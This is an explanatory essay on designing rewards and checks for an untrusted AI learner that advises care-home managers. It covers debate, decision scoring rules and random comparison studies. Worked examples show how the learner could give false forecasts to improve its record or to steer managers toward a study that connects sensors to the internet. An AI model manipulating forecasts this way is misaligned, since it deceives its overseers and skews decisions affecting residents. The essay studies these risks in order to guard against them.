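Two advisers can do better than one. The first gives a summary, and the second, the reviewer, may split its categories further. Let S₁ be the simplicity of the original summary and S₂ its simplicity after the review, each between 0 and 1. The first adviser gets 2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if the reviewer's version changes the decision, and the reviewer gets the negative of that total. If a summary with two outcomes has a simplicity of 0.8 and one with three has a simplicity of 0.6, the rewards are as follows.

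| What the reviewer does with the two-outcome summary | Adviser's reward | Reviewer's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats it | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Adds a distinction that changes nothing | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Adds a distinction that changes the decision | −3.0 | 3.0 |

The reviewer gains only by finding something that matters to the decision. An adviser that expects this mentions the anxiety in its own summary, and gets 0.6 when the reviewer repeats that summary. In another version, the adviser can reply to the reviewer with a further distinction, for example that most of the anxiety fades within a week, and it avoids the penalty if this changes the decision back.

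The result assumes that both advisers act only to maximise these rewards and have the same beliefs. If two copies of one model both favour sensors in the building for other reasons, both may leave out the anxiety. If neither has considered corridors, the reviewer can't add them. Hudson and colleagues tested the idea on recognising handwritten digits and judging computer code, which have right answers. Still, the care service could give the reviewer's job to people, such as a nurse or a committee of residents, and pay them when they find a distinction that would change the managers' minds.

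### Forecasts for studies that nobody runs

The managers could ask the learner to forecast how well each possible study would work, and then run the study with the best forecast. But if they score only that study's forecast, the learner can gain by lying about the other studies, as an oracle could with its forecasts for sensors and quick help.

Suppose staff will run one of four studies, A, B, C and D, and a panel of nurses will then judge whether it settled the question. The learner forecasts each study's chance of settling the question, and its penalty is the squared error. It knows the true chances, and it can either report them or claim that A, B and C are hopeless.

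| Study | True chance of settling the question | Average penalty for an honest forecast | Average penalty for a forecast of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If the learner is honest, the managers run A, and the learner's average penalty is 0.21. If it forecasts zero for A, B and C and is honest about D, the managers run D, and the learner's average penalty falls to 0.09. The learner's record then looks excellent, even though the managers chose a study that will almost certainly fail.

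Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, worked out which scores reward an adviser for honesty when its forecasts help to determine which option people choose. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give a simple recipe. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being the one they carry out, and divides the usual score by that chance:

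score = s(forecast, outcome) / probability of running that study

On average, the probability of running a study cancels out, so each forecast counts in full regardless of which study is most likely to be run. There is also a proof that, in a market of forecasters, no scoring rule makes honesty strictly best unless every option has some chance of being chosen.

In the care service, the managers could run the favourite in 90 per cent of rounds and draw one of the four studies at random in the other 10 per cent. Each study that isn't the favourite then has a probability of 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 of being run, and a weight of 1 / 0.025 = 40. The favourite has a probability of 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925 and a weight of about 1.08. If the learner forecasts zero for A to make D the favourite, that forecast now adds 0.025 × 40 × 0.70 = 0.70 to its average penalty. Its total is 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.89,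 compared with 0.79 if it forecasts honestly.

These are averages, and the results of 20 rounds may be far from them. In 20 rounds, the managers would expect to run a non-favourite only once or twice, and there is a 21 per cent chance that they would never run one. If they did run one, the learner could lose 40 points for a single bad forecast. If they drew at random in only 1 per cent of rounds, the weight would rise to 400. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* proves that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the chance of running an option approaches zero. An AI's rewards needn't be real money, but its training would probably be erratic if they were nearly always small and occasionally enormous.

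A promise to draw at random is also hard to believe. In the same paper's example, a project manager who asks experts which of two developers will finish on time must be willing to hire the slower one now and then. If the draw selects D, the service's managers will be tempted to draw again, because they have just read that D has a 10 per cent chance of success. They could let somebody outside the service make the draw in public. They should also remove unacceptable studies before they ask for forecasts. If they would veto a study after the draw, it has no chance of running, so the learner can give any forecast for it without being tested against a result.

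### When the proposer already has a favourite

Chen and Kash assume that the expert cares which option people choose only because the choice affects its score. The weights keep the scoring rule from giving the expert a reason to influence that choice, but they don't remove any reason the learner already has.

Suppose study D would connect the building's sensors to the internet, and the learner wants that connection. To favor D with the smallest added penalty, the learner can falsely forecast about 0.475 for all four studies, with D very slightly ahead. This adds 0.21 to its average penalty and raises D's chance of running from 0.025 to 0.925, so the learner gains by lying if the connection is worth more than 0.23 points to it. Multiplying every score by 100 would raise that threshold to 23 points, but the managers don't know whether the connection is worth more than that to the learner.

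*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who do care about the decision. The rules compensate the expert when the decision maker chooses something the expert likes less, which again requires some knowledge of the expert's preferences. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) avoids the random draws by having the decision maker ask only for a recommendation and reward the expert according to how well it turns out. This works for any decision maker who wants the best result on average. But it gives an untrusted learner a stake in the outcome, and the managers learn nothing about the studies the learner didn't recommend.

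Adding more forecasters doesn't help if the managers pay each one for improving on the last forecast. In the 2014 paper's example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. According to the current forecasts, solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind has a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she can expect to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

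*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes two forecasters compete by setting each one's reward to its own accuracy minus its rival's. A predictable study makes both of them more accurate, so neither gains by steering the managers towards it. The managers can then always run the study that looks best. This assumes that the forecasters know the same things and that neither wants the internet connection.

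### Running another study beside the recommended one

A simpler check is to run a second study in every round. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking an oracle which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. The funders can't tell much from that project's result alone, so they also fund one picked at random from the list and reward the oracle for the difference between the two results. Their judgments of the projects can be entirely subjective.

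In the care service, a panel could mark each study out of 10 for how much the managers learnt from it, without knowing which one the learner chose. If a flu outbreak spoils every study that month, both marks fall and the difference stays about the same. If marks for individual studies typically vary by 2 points, an average advantage of about 1.3 points after 20 rounds would be hard to explain by luck. The weighted scheme would have produced only one or two comparisons by then, but it needs half as many studies. The staff should also use different residents for the two studies, or one may affect the other's results.

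A random choice is easy to beat if half the list is poor. A better comparison is a study that a nurse designs before she sees the learner's proposal. Suppose she suggests private interviews with every resident and the learner suggests a trial with volunteers. If 30 per cent of the residents interviewed say they want sensors and 80 per cent of the volunteers accept them, the managers know they must explain the gap before they install anything. The comparison also gives them an idea of what they would lose without the learner.

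### Before and after the results

Before a study begins, the learner should write down what each reading predicts. In the trial with the polite residents, written predictions of 90 and 10 per cent acceptance would have shown that neither reading fitted the actual 60 per cent. Without them, the learner could claim afterwards that it had expected 60 per cent.

The managers should be more careful about committing to a fixed decision rule. Iqbal and Rainforth list an analysis plan fixed in advance as one of the rules under which more informative data can lead to worse decisions. If the managers commit to installing sensors when more than half the residents accept them, this gives the learner an exact target for its study. The managers could fix the main measurement and the end date in advance but stay free to discount a "yes" they have reason to doubt.

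Afterwards, someone who hasn't seen the learner's conclusion should analyse the data, preferably without knowing which group had the sensors. This catches arithmetic mistakes and results that the learner ignored, but not faults in the study itself. Repeating the study doesn't catch those faults either. If polite residents accept sensors they don't want, a faithful repeat will only make the managers more certain of something false. They would learn more from a secret ballot. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar point about their proofs, which sometimes provide stronger evidence than a replication because they test the result in a different way.

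Research ideas written by language models have looked better on paper than they turned out, so the managers should also judge proposals by their results. Results are easier to judge in a laboratory, where a program that doesn't work fails its tests and a chemical reaction can be repeated elsewhere with fresh ingredients. A bad study of what residents want still produces a precise-looking percentage. The study may also change the residents, which is one reason it needs ethics review even when a chemistry experiment wouldn't.

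The managers can at least ask the residents whether they recognise the learner's conclusions about them. The learner could write a short account of what each resident wants. The staff could then show each resident her own account in private, beside an anonymous one about somebody else, and ask which is hers. If 15 out of 20 residents pick their own, guessing is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a result that good only 2 per cent of the time. The learner writes both accounts, so a persuasive style shouldn't favour either. A resident might still recognise herself from a detail about her daughter, so the staff should remove everything from the accounts except the wishes.
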